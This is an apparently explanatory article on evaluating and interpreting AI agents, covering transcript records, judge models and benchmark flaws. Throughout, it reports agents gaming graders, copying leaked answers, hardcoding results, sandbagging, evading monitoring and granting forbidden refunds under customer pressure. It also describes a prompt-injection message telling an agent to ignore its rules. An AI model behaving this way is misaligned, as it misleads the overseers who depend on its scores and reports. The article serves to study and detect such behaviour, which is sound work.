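# Interpretability of agent systems: explaining how an AI agent earned its score

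## What an agent is made of and what its score leaves out

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a search or a database update, receives the result, and repeats this until it stops. Developers usually measure an agent by counting how many tasks it passes in a collection. The interpretability of agent systems is the study of what the agent did to pass, which of its parts contributed, which steps mattered, and what inside the model produced those steps.

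Any test of an agent involves a model, a scaffold, an environment and a grader. The model is the trained neural network, which takes in and produces text. The scaffold is what developers build around it: the prompts, the tools, the memory, and the control code that feeds results back to the model. Each separable part of a scaffold, such as a search tool or a planning prompt, is a component. The environment is whatever the agent's actions change, such as a shop's order database, and the grader is the program or model that turns the result into a score. Some papers call the scaffold a harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers from January 2026, distinguishes this agent harness from the evaluation harness, the software that hands out tasks, records steps and adds up grades. The guide also notes that a score for "an agent" measures the model and the scaffold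 working together, which is easy to forget when a ranking lists only model names.

### One run of an invented support agent

A hypothetical customer-support agent handles refund requests for an online shop and passes 80 of 100 test tasks. A run is a single attempt at a task, from first instruction to final grade, and a step is one action together with its result. In one task, a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent reads the ticket, searches the refund policy, and finds that the shop refunds the price of a damaged item, but not the delivery charge, if the customer complains within 30 days. It looks up the order and finds that the kettle cost $40, plus $6 for delivery, and arrived 12 days ago. It refunds $40, tells the customer, and stops.

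The transcript, the written record of the run, contains the instructions, the actions and their results, any reasoning text the model wrote, and the final message. The grader in this invented test checks only the final database. It compares the database with a target version, finds one refund of $40 on the right order, and records a pass.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a real benchmark, works in much the same way. It simulates retail and airline help desks where a second language model plays the customer, and each task has only one correct final database. The reward is r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1. r_action is 1 if the final database matches the target, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, such as an amount of money. This scoring is fast and objective, but Yao and colleagues acknowledged that a reward of 1 might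 be "necessary but not sufficient" for success. For example, an agent could issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the policy but produces the same final database.

A score can also be too low. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, because it found a loophole in the policy and gave the customer a better solution than the one the test counted as correct.

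### Three ways to the same refund

Suppose the invented agent runs the kettle ticket three times, and all three runs pass with the database in the same final state. In the first run, the agent applies the policy, as above. In the second, it never opens the policy or the order details, and refunds $40 because that is the shop's most common refund. In the third, its memory still contains a note from an earlier test session giving the answer for this order, and the agent copies it.

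If the kettle's price rises to $55 and the task is repeated, the agent that applies the policy refunds $55, while the guesser and the copier still refund $40 and fail. If the price stays at its original value and the leftover note changes to $35, only the copier's refund changes.

Behavioural scientists call it equifinality when different processes reach the same endpoint. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, apply the term to agents. Let π be an agent's way of choosing actions, M(π) its score, and φ(π) a property of interest, such as whether it follows the refund rules. If two agents have M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B), then M does not identify φ. A behavioural test adds a measurement B of the agent's actions that differs whenever φ differs. Changing the kettle's price is a crude test of this kind. Cherep et al. describe a support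 agent that gives every complainer a full refund and earns the same satisfaction rating as one that works through the problem, and they suggest checking whether conversations get longer as complaints get harder.

How many real passes hide something similar depends heavily on what researchers count. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) ran three models on τ-bench and had a judge model, a language model that labels transcripts, check each run for forbidden actions, misstated policies, invented data, claims that did not match the agent's actions, ignored wishes and unanswered questions. Between 27% and 78% of passes contained at least one violation, depending on the model and the domain. In the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 had a higher success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking (0.68 against 0.61), but a lower one when only passes without violations counted (0.16 against 0.27).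 The judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the agents under test, though a manual reading of all 131 flagged airline passes confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. The larger weakness is that the count disqualifies a pass for a badly worded rule just as it does for a forbidden refund. Some passes were accidents in which the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got to carry it out.

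The figure is lower for coding agents. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) classed 10.7% of 1,136 passing runs as "Lucky Passes", with rates from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. In these runs the agent's patch passed the tests, but the agent had retried blindly, repeatedly broken the code, skipped checks or worked in a disordered sequence. The rate depends on the paper's cutoff on a composite quality score.

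Luo and Peng (2026) tested this kind of copying experimentally in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*. They gave three small open models the same questions with an added source that contained either the correct answer or a matched wrong one. Scores were 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher with the correct answer, so a good part of the success depended on which answer was planted. The experiment shows that agents will use such material, but it doesn't measure how often they come across it, because Luo and Peng planted the answers themselves.

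A stricter grader leaves less out of the score. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) scores the goal, the process and the supporting evidence separately, then multiplies the three scores. A code repair that passes every test therefore still gets a joint score of 0 if the agent never ran the tests on its final version. Anthropic's sample refund task requires an identity check and caps the refund at $100. Such rules would catch the invented agent when it skips the policy search, but not an agent that runs the search, ignores the result and guesses.

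### Five questions in one

Somebody who asks what the invented agent is doing could want any of five answers, and each needs its own evidence.

| Question | For the invented support agent | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Did it open the policy before it issued the refund? | A complete transcript, and the state of the database before and after |
| Did it do the task as intended? | Did it apply the refund rules or take a shortcut, a way of satisfying the grader without doing the task? | A written standard for the task, checks on the route, and new runs with changed facts |
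| Which part contributed? | Would it still pass 80 tasks without the policy search? | Scores on the same tasks with that part removed or exchanged, over repeated runs |
| Which step mattered? | Did this refund depend on the order lookup? | Replay: restoring the run to an earlier point, changing one step, and letting the agent continue |
| What inside the model produced an action? | What computation led to the figure of $40? | Access to the model's internal activations, and experiments that alter them |

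Even finding out what happened can be hard. *Atlas* (2026), which presents a workspace for reviewing long research runs, reports that researchers struggled to recover the consequential decisions in runs they had delegated to agents. A perfect record would still leave the other questions open. A transcript can show that the agent searched the policy before refunding $40, but not whether it would have made the refund without searching.

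A component's contribution is usually an average, so it can differ from what the component's steps did in a single run. The policy search might add twenty passes across the invented agent's 100 tasks but make no difference on the kettle ticket, where the usual amount happens to be right.

It is also easy to blame the wrong step. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a support agent that receives a message with an embedded instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent checks the order, decides on a refund, calls the refund tool and ends with a polite message. The tool call issues the refund, but the agent made the decision in the step before.

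The model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before acting, is part of the record of what happened. Using it as evidence of what goes on inside the model requires a separate test of whether it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the action.

### Why methods for single predictions fall short

Researchers had many explanation methods before agents arrived, most of which explain one model output for one input. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affected its classification. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the original model near a single input. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the input features using Shapley values, which average each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added.

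An agent's run, by contrast, is a sequence of states, actions and observations, which *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) writes as (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T), with success judged over the whole sequence. Each action helps to determine the next input. An attribution method applied to the invented agent's refund step might well identify the leftover note as the source of the $40, which would be useful, but it could not show how the note got there or whether the agent would have looked up the order without it. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) similarly argues that methods built for isolated prompts cannot identify when an agent's reasoning begins to go wrong.

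Chaduvula and colleagues ran a small test of this contrast. On a job-advert classifier, the explanations were stable under small changes to the data, with a rank correlation of 0.86. For agents, they took runs on 50 airline tasks from τ-bench and had a judge model mark each run for six kinds of problem, such as losing track of the state of a booking. They then trained a simple model to predict passes from those marks and applied SHAP to it. SHAP ranked the six problems by overall influence but could not locate the fault in any particular run. This limitation was almost inevitable, because six yes-or-no marks per run don't record the order of events. Chaduvula and colleagues accept that attribution at a single step can be informative if it comes with the agent's available choices and its current state.

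The broader case comes from another Vector Institute group. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, argue that explaining each part of an agent, however well, does not add up to an explanation of the system. They see three obstacles:

- Explanations of different parts come in units that do not compare: pixels for an image model, words for a language model, log entries for a tool.
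- Errors travel through time. A misreading at step t may restrict the reasoning at t+2, affect the choice of tool at t+4 and cause a visible failure only at t+7.
- A deployed system serves many users at once, so an investigator must first work out which of thousands of local explanations belong to the request that failed.

The point about errors travelling is the most important, because it applies even to an agent as simple as the invented one. The difficulty with simultaneous users looks more like a matter of careful logging. Zhu and colleagues go too far when they claim that SHAP cannot divide credit among an agent's components because most combinations of components are undefined or trivially fail (without perception, for instance, nothing downstream works). A combination that fails still has a score of zero, and if every component is indispensable, the Shapley value splits the credit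 equally, which is unhelpful but well defined. Many components are also optional. The invented agent can run without its memory, and a developer can measure the effect.

The group's later paper, *Position: Accountable Deployment of Agentic AI Demands Layered, System-Level Interpretability*, written for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, develops the argument into a framework named ATLIS. The framework applies five layers of analysis, from monitoring of behaviour to safety oversight, across five stages of deployment. Lightweight monitoring runs all the time, and an incident triggers more intensive analysis. In the paper's illustrative example, a palliative-care system's referrals begin to drift, and the layers trace the drift to the weighting of memory and a handoff between parts. Zhu and colleagues offer the framework as a blueprint. Neither paper tests a method, so it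 is unknown whether the framework would find such a fault in a working system.

### What the gap costs

A score of 80 is a poor guide to how an agent will do on new tasks, though it might seem enough to somebody who only wants refunds handled. If the invented agent guesses the usual amount, its score will hold only until the shop changes its prices. Cherep and colleagues argue that an agent's process is often the most reliable source of information about what it will do when conditions change. An average also hides how consistent the agent is. An agent that scores 80 could always pass the same 80 tasks, or it could have a four-in-five chance of passing each task, which would give it only about a 51% chance of passing the same task three times in a row. On τ-bench's retail tasks, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, passed about 61% of single attempts but passed all eight attempts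 on only about 25% of tasks.

Relying on the score alone also makes an agent harder to fix. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* describes a coding agent whose score drops. The model may have become overconfident on ambiguous prompts, failed to run the tests, or made up a command option, and an end-to-end score usually doesn't show which of these happened. In the invented case, improving the policy search would not help if the agent never consults the policy.

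Expense is another reason to find out what each part of an agent contributes. Anthropic describes a scaffold for long coding jobs that has a planner, a generator and an evaluator, and runs in sessions of several hours. A developer would like to know which of these parts are worth their expense. The obvious approach is to remove one and see how the score changes, but this misses any contribution the test doesn't measure. If the invented agent still passes 80 tasks without its policy search, the search may be useless, or the tasks may never have required the agent to read the policy.

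An agent's mistakes do more harm when its actions are hard to undo. Sahoo and colleagues warn that agents which succeed by repeated trial and error may behave unpredictably in such settings. A coding agent that retries until the tests pass does little damage in an isolated copy of the code, but a support agent that retried in the same way would send customers real money on each attempt.

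## Recording runs and reading their transcripts

A support agent could arrive at a $40 refund by applying the policy, guessing, or copying an old note. A developer can tell these runs apart afterwards only if the software running the agent recorded enough of each one and somebody reads the record. One person could read 100 refund tickets, but real evaluations can produce thousands of transcripts, some millions of tokens long (the word fragments that language models process). Researchers therefore have language models, called judge models, do most of the reading, and check part of it themselves.

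### What a record has to hold

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides the record of a run into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts, the execution is the loop of model text, tool calls and results, and the outputs are the submission and its grading. The table lists what a usable record contains and what readers lose when a part is missing.

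| Part of the record | What nobody can tell without it |
|---|---|
| Everything the agent received: system prompt, task, tool descriptions, worked examples, memory, limits on steps or cost | Whether an odd move broke a rule or followed one, and whether the agent already had the answer |
| The exact model, its settings and its provider | Whether two runs tested the same agent |
| Every action with its details, and every result, including errors | Whether the agent looked up the order before refunding, and whether a tool was broken |
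| The model's reasoning text, if the provider releases it | Considerations that left no mark on the actions |
| The final submission and the reason the run stopped | Whether the agent failed, refused or ran out of time |
| The grader's input, rule and decision | Whether the score was right |

An agent's inputs can be hard to reconstruct because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each add instructions. A judge model that lacks this context can mistake normal behaviour for a fault. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) had judges look for broken tools in CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published papers. Some of the judges' false alarms were about software packages that CORE-Bench leaves out on purpose because installing them is part of the task.

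A similar omission can block an agent's legitimate work. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) added automatic checks that could stop a customer-service agent from changing the database. The checks rejected valid requests, probably because they worked from a digest of the evidence that left out the order's status and the customer's authentication.

A model's name is not enough to identify it. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some providers replace a model without notice and keep the same name.

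How much the reasoning text adds depends on the behaviour. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts from software and research tasks. Judges needed the reasoning text to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, but it helped them little in detecting reward hacking, which is taking shortcuts. METR suspects that shortcuts usually show up in the agent's code, while sandbagging may leave no visible sign. The reasoning in the sandbagging examples was also unusually explicit. METR produced these examples by instructing a model to underperform, then had another model edit out mentions of the instruction, which left lines such as "I want to sabotage this task".

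Reading outputs matters most when a score is too low. Mohl and colleagues cite an audit by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found that one model had submitted a refusal as its answer on about 30% of its tasks. These refusals lower the pass rate just as inability would. Grading errors can also lower a score. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug in HCAST, METR's task collection, that led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

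A fault in the scoring code or the test environment won't appear in a transcript if the agent's run doesn't trigger it. Finding it requires other evidence, such as the code itself.

### From a question to a rubric

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for reading transcripts: choose the claim to test, confirm that the record is complete enough to test it, validate the labels against human readers, and relate the labels to outcomes. They want these principles to replace open-ended questions such as "did the agent cheat?", which two careful readers could easily answer differently.

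The kinds of mistakes that matter most in a judge depend on the claim being tested. To find out whether a coding agent ever deletes a database, a researcher needs only a few confirmed incidents. A person can quickly dismiss a false alarm, so the judge should above all miss very little. If the question is whether a habit causes success, the researcher has to watch for both misses and false alarms, because either can bias the estimate. The claim also determines how much of the record is necessary. The execution alone may be enough to find skilful moves, but a reader needs the full instructions and constraints to call something a shortcut.

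A rubric usually starts as a general question, which the researcher narrows by reading transcripts and noting what could be mistaken for the behaviour. For the invented agent, "did it guess the refund?" might become "did it issue a refund without opening the order?" The researcher would soon find a ticket in which the customer had pasted in the receipt, so the agent knew the price without a lookup. The rubric would then need another condition for such cases.

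Once the rubric is final, people label a set of transcripts that weren't used to write it, ideally with similar numbers of flagged and unflagged ones. Comparing their labels with the judge's gives the judge's precision, the share of flagged transcripts that show the behaviour, and its recall, the share of transcripts with the behaviour that it flags. Testing on the transcripts used for drafting would make the judge look more accurate than it is, since the researcher has already adjusted the wording to fit them.

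Two tools automate much of the routine work of reading transcripts. Inspect Scout, an open-source library developed by Meridian Labs with the UK AI Security Institute, runs automated "scanners" over transcripts. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, splits an analysis into query steps, which select and group runs, and reading steps, in which a judge model applies a prompt to each run and cites the passages that support its verdict (Transluce, *Introducing Analysis Plans*, 2026).

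In Transluce's demonstration, a coding agent wrote a plan to take 200 passing runs from the software benchmark SWE-rebench and have a judge score each from 1 to 10 for signs of cheating. A person approved the plan before the judge started. Transluce found instances of cheating in about 15 minutes. The citations make it easy to check the runs that a judge flags, but they don't help find cheating in the runs it doesn't flag.

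### An airline benchmark with 25 faulty tasks

Kirgis and colleagues tried out their principles on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, using the records of 13 agents built on models such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They measured pass^5, the share of tasks that an agent passes on all five attempts. For a task with n attempts and c passes, the estimate is C(c,5)/C(n,5), the fraction of sets of five attempts that contain only passes. The agent's score is the average of these estimates over tasks.

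The researchers first looked for tasks with success rates below 5% and tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones did, since both patterns suggest a problem with the test. Two judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then received the policy, transcript and answer key for each failed run. Following a rubric, they checked whether the agent had obeyed the written policy and reasonably done what the customer wanted, and looked for a fault in the task only if it had done both. Finally, the researchers checked every task by hand.

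Of the 50 tasks, 25 were faulty. In nine, the expected actions contradicted the policy. Another eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and the remaining eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. One answer key required a cancellation that the policy forbids, so an agent that followed the rules would fail. Without the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

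The increase comes mostly from a smaller denominator. If half the tasks average 40.0% and all of them together average 20.8%, the faulty half must have averaged 1.6%. Agents almost never passed those tasks five times in a row, so removing them halved the number of tasks and kept nearly all the successes. Removing tasks because agents fail them would raise any score, so the correction is valid only if the faults are real. Most of the faults are well supported. A team at Amazon had flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25, and Kirgis and colleagues discovered that work only after finishing their own.

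The judges were not accurate enough to do this without human review. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones (recall 0.92, precision 0.66). Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better (0.96 and 0.73). Both judges flagged the same 29 tasks, at least four of which were sound by the human standard. Because the judges can make the same mistake, their agreement is weak evidence that a task is faulty.

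The same transcripts also showed how often agents break the rules when customers try to talk them into it, as customers will in deployment. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to push for something the policy forbids. A judge marked the runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

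### Leaked examples and answers found online

Kapoor and colleagues set up the Holistic Agent Leaderboard mainly to compare models, scaffolds and costs, but they also studied the transcripts it produced. Their 21,730 runs covered nine models and nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. They used Docent to apply rubrics to 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks, which came from 36 pairings of model and scaffold.

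A leak in the official τ-bench code invalidated part of Kapoor and colleagues' own results. The code includes a scaffold that shows the agent some worked examples before it starts, and those examples contained actual test tasks. Agents using the scaffold resembled the invented agent that copies its refund from a leftover note. The leak was not apparent from the scores, and Kapoor and colleagues noticed it only after paying for the runs. They then dropped the scaffold from the comparison.

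In eight other cases, agents found the correct answer online, either in a copy of the benchmark's dataset on the hosting site Hugging Face or in a research paper. On AssistantBench, whose questions require web research, some agents scored higher by guessing from common patterns than by searching. On two scientific benchmarks, agents sometimes wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. These counts are minimums. Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of flagged transcripts by hand, which estimates the judge's precision but not how many cases it missed.

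The transcripts also gave reasons to think some scores were too low. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file. AssistantBench tells agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but the scaffold told them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models followed the scaffold and returned an explanation, which the grader treated as a wrong answer. A score of zero also hides large differences in harm, because web benchmarks give it both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's credit card number.

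### Behaviour that goes with success

Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that took explicit steps to verify their work, such as writing tests or comparing search results, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This is an association, and it could arise because easier tasks allow both verification and success. Developers may well be right to make agents check their work, but this finding alone doesn't show that checking causes success.

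Suppose that 60 of the invented agent's tickets are easy and 40 are hard. It passes 90% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones, for 54 + 26 = 80 passes. Checking its work has no effect on either rate. The agent runs out of steps on hard tickets, so it checks its work on only 50 tickets, all of them easy. It passes 45 of those, or 90%. Of the other 50 tickets, it passes 9 easy and 26 hard ones, or 70%. The agent is therefore 29% more likely to pass when it checks its work, even though checking doesn't help.

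Comparing repeated runs of the same task would remove the difference in difficulty, but runs that collapse early would still count as unverified failures, because an agent needs a candidate answer before it can verify one. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise against causal claims without an experiment. Their fourth principle starts with counting how often the behaviour occurs among passes and among failures. If a shortcut occurs almost only in failed runs, it has not inflated the score. The next step is to calculate the risk ratio, which is the success rate with the behaviour divided by the rate without it. With enough data, the last step is a regression that allows for differences between tasks and models.

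Chaduvula and colleagues made such counts for the problems that their GPT-5 judge marked in 50 airline runs. The clearest result was for losing track of a booking's state, which the judge marked in 53% of failed runs and 19% of passing ones, a ratio of 2.7. Runs with this problem succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it.

SHAP ranked this problem second in overall influence, behind departures from the customer's goal, but could not locate problems within a run. The judge had the whole transcript, so it could identify a constraint that a particular run had broken and point to the passage a developer would need to make a repair. Chaduvula and colleagues had no independent record of where each run went wrong, however, so they showed that rubric reading yields a location but did not test whether that location is correct.

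The sample is also small, and the reported figures are slightly inconsistent. Chaduvula and colleagues report 28 passes and 22 failures, but their percentages fit only 31 and 19. If those are the correct counts, the state-tracking result rests on ten failed runs and six successful ones. Incorrect tool use was more common among passes (45%) than failures (32%), which they attribute to agents attempting more complex operations. Kirgis and colleagues would treat such a reversal as a possible sign of a bad rubric. It may also mean very little, because Kapoor and colleagues found that on two of their benchmarks almost every run, successful or not, contained at least one failed tool call.

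### When most alarms are false

A judge can look accurate in a test and still produce mostly false alarms, because the behaviours researchers care about are often rare. If 50 of 1,000 passing transcripts contain a shortcut, a judge with 90% recall flags 45 of them. If it also flags 10% of the 950 sound transcripts, that adds 95 false alarms. Only 45 of the 140 flagged transcripts, or 32%, then contain a shortcut.

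In general, if a fraction p of transcripts show the behaviour, and the judge has recall R and false-alarm rate F, then its precision is pR / (pR + (1 − p)F). When p is small, F affects precision far more than R does. In this example, lowering the false-alarm rate from 10% to 5% raises precision to about 49%, and lowering it to 1% raises precision to 83%. Raising recall to 100% at the original false-alarm rate raises precision only to 34%.

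Real judges achieve rates like these. On MALT, the best judges in METR's 2025 tests caught 80% to 90% of misbehaviour at a false-alarm rate of 5%. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Hall and Thompson still consider the judges unsuitable for uses that require catching almost every case, because a more sensitive judge raises many more false alarms.

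They find judges much more useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, because they can correct the estimate if they know the judge's error rates. The judge in the example flags 14% of transcripts. If R is the share of transcripts with the behaviour that it flags, and F is the share without the behaviour that it flags, the prevalence is p = (0.14 − F) / (R − F) = (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05. This is the correct figure, even though two in three of the judge's flags are wrong. But the result is sensitive to F. If the true false-alarm rate were 12%, the same flags would imply a prevalence of only 2.6%. The estimate can therefore be no better than the set of transcripts without the behaviour on which people measured F.

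Rarer behaviours require more effort to avoid false alarms. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, applied judges to 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents overstating their success in about 2%, and severe cases of evading monitoring in about another 2%. For either behaviour, a false-alarm rate of 10% would produce more than 800 false cases alongside some 170 real ones. The rubrics therefore have the judge mark whether the behaviour is present, whether the decision is a "tough call" and whether the case is severe. Zhang focused on false positives among the severe cases when refining the rubrics.

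### Testing a judge against people

All of this assumes that somebody has measured the judge's error rates, which is laborious. Mohl and colleagues made one of the most careful attempts. They wrote Inspect Scout scanners for four kinds of benchmark flaw, developed them on one set of transcripts, and froze them before testing them on another. Five people graded transcripts from 0 (no evidence of a flaw) to 3 (a flaw that affects the pass rate), and a grade of 2 or more counted as a flaw.

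| Flaw | GPT-5.4: flawed transcripts caught | GPT-5.4: sound ones cleared | Sonnet 4.6: flawed transcripts caught | Sonnet 4.6: sound ones cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could reach the answer | 70% | 84% | 42% | 95% |
| Answer format unclear | 25% | 97% | 45% | 89% |
| Task open to guessing | 93% | 86% | 44% | 94% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 89% | 17% | 92% |

The judge models' accuracy in this table varies too much by model and type of problem to summarize in a single figure. GPT-5.4 caught almost every guessable task but missed three quarters of the unclear answer formats. Sonnet 4.6 was nearly useless at detecting broken tools. The scanners did find real problems. For example, one CORE-Bench task told the agent to run three scripts and report the labels in the resulting plot, but the agent read the labels in the plotting script instead. Other cases were ambiguous. In a security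 benchmark, an agent used a secret key that it apparently remembered from training, and neither the scanners nor the human grader could determine whether that was a violation.

Mohl and colleagues calculate that a person must read about 75 transcripts without finding a flaw to rule out a flaw rate above 5%, and a scanner must read about 120. If a fraction v of transcripts are flawed and the reader detects a share s of those, the chance of finding no flaws in n transcripts is (1 − vs)ⁿ. They assumed that people detect 80% of flaws and scanners 50%. With v = 0.05, that chance is about 5% for a person reading 75 transcripts or a scanner reading 120. The formula assumes that transcripts are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not, so a benchmark with many repeats requires reading more transcripts.

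Measuring recall takes far more reading. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed flaws, which at a flaw rate of 10% means reading about 1,000 transcripts. They saved effort by reading a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones and correcting for this with weights. In the example of 1,000 passing runs, people might read all 140 flagged transcripts and one in five of the 860 unflagged ones. If they confirm 45 shortcuts among the flagged transcripts and one among the unflagged, that one counts as five, and the estimated recall is 45/50, or 90%. If they happened to find two among the unflagged, the estimate would be 45/55, or 82%, and if they found none, it would be 100%. Even with weighting, Mohl and colleagues could only place GPT-5.4's recall for broken tools between 42% and 100%.

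Human labels have weaknesses too. In the held-out test, the graders could see the scanners' output, which probably drew their grades towards the scanners' and made the agreement look better than it was. It would be safer for at least some graders to work without seeing the judge's verdict. Mohl and colleagues also warn that people overlook things in long transcripts full of code.

Error rates measured for one judge do not apply to another. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models score 2,904 coding sessions for severity from 1 to 10, and some models were systematically harsher than others. A cutoff of 7 can therefore flag different sessions depending on the judge. How the transcript is prepared also affects the results. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, removing the reasoning text from the judge's input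 helped a small judge but neither of two larger commercial ones. Results were worse when a weaker model chose the excerpts for a stronger judge to read. Anyone who changes the judge or the excerpts has to repeat the validation.

### The objection that judges only move the problem

A reasonable objection to using one unreliable model to examine another is that the judge then needs evaluating too, and so on without end. Kirgis and colleagues reply that they expect transcript analysis only to supply useful information at a reasonable cost, not to solve evaluation. They argue that looking for one specified behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent reader. Reading also takes less computation, they argue, because the judge goes through a transcript only a few times, while the agent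 calls its model at every step. They add that an evaluator can learn more from reading a few transcripts closely than from additional runs.

The claim about difficulty holds less well for long transcripts. In *RH-Detect*, the four strongest judges were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two sources with long tool-use transcripts than on the other four open-ended sources. Models that read transcripts can also be biased. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face. According to Hall and Thompson, METR's team had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to models. The team warned, they report, that one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about without questioning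 it. A judge with this bias would accept the invented agent's guessed refund because the agent's reasoning called it standard practice. The team spent roughly $400,000 on model use.

The regress stops, however, at the transcripts that people label themselves. A judge with a measured precision of 0.66 has a known error, unlike an unexamined pass rate. The stronger worry is that evaluators will skip this measurement because they mistake a judge's consistency for accuracy. In Im's experiment on 2,160 airline and retail runs, the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked again, but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of runs.

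Im's results also show that some questions don't need a judge. In 11 runs the agent made a forbidden change to the database. The judge passed at least 10 of them, even when given the policy document, and a stronger judge still passed 6. A simple rule caught all 11 without calling a model, by comparing whether a change was due with whether the record contained one. Such a rule works only where somebody can specify beforehand when a change is due, which is often possible for refunds. A developer who can write the rule should try it before writing a rubric.

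## Checking whether the agent did the task it was scored on

Reading transcripts can reveal a suspicious step in a passing run, such as the invented support agent opening a file of old answers. That step alone doesn't prove the score is too high, because the agent may have ignored the file or copied an amount it would have worked out correctly anyway. To find out, a developer lists the ways an agent could satisfy the grader without doing the task and looks for attempts to use them. After confirming that an attempt affected the score, the developer blocks that method and runs the tasks again to compare scores.

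### From a suspicious step to a confirmed shortcut

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts these routes by the part of the test that makes them possible. The table gives an example of each kind for the invented agent.

| Where the route opens | Example for the support agent |
|---|---|
| Answer source | Somebody has posted the test tickets and their correct refunds online |
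| Hidden state | A leftover answer file sits in a folder the agent can read |
| Generation mechanism | Every fifth test ticket is a refusal, so the agent can predict the outcome |
| Interaction feedback | The grader reports how far off each refund was, and the agent may try again |
| Evaluation pipeline | The grader records a pass when the agent submits nothing |

Some shortcuts, such as making up a results file, work on almost any task. Others exploit how one particular task is scored. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that recognising these requires knowing what real progress on that task looks like. Shao and colleagues built an example from a task in which an agent must work out which variables cause which. The program that generated the data happened to list causes before their effects. Code that relied on this order looked like an ordinary modelling choice, and it raised the score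 from 0.018 to 0.639.

Before the real test starts, evaluators can find some of the ways an agent could score well without doing the task. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) presents 20 tasks in which agents repair live software. The team kept a task only if a correct repair passed and a run that did nothing failed, and they had other agents try to game it first. A do-nothing run takes little effort, and it might well have exposed a fault that Shao and colleagues found in the benchmark WildClawBench, where an agent read a book chapter, stopped without writing the summary, and received full marks.

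Finding attempts to cheat requires reading the whole run. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) studied 314 runs that contained cheating, and the median first attempt came 60% of the way through, after the agent had done legitimate work. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a program that flags warning signs, such as a search through a project's version history. A judge model then reads every passing run, flagged or not, and another judge challenges its verdict. A pass counts as a violation only if the record shows how the agent got around the task, that it chose to do so, and that the workaround was relevant to the grade.

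A separate check is needed to show whether a shortcut affected the grade, because agents leave some shortcuts unused and fail at others. In one task that Shao and colleagues audited, the expected results were readable in a test folder, but the agent never accessed them and wrote a genuine solution. In a planning task that Zheng and colleagues describe, the agent got its answer into a protected folder by an unintended route, but the grader rejected the answer and gave a reward of 0. A score can also be misleading when the agent hasn't tried a shortcut, as the empty book summary shows.

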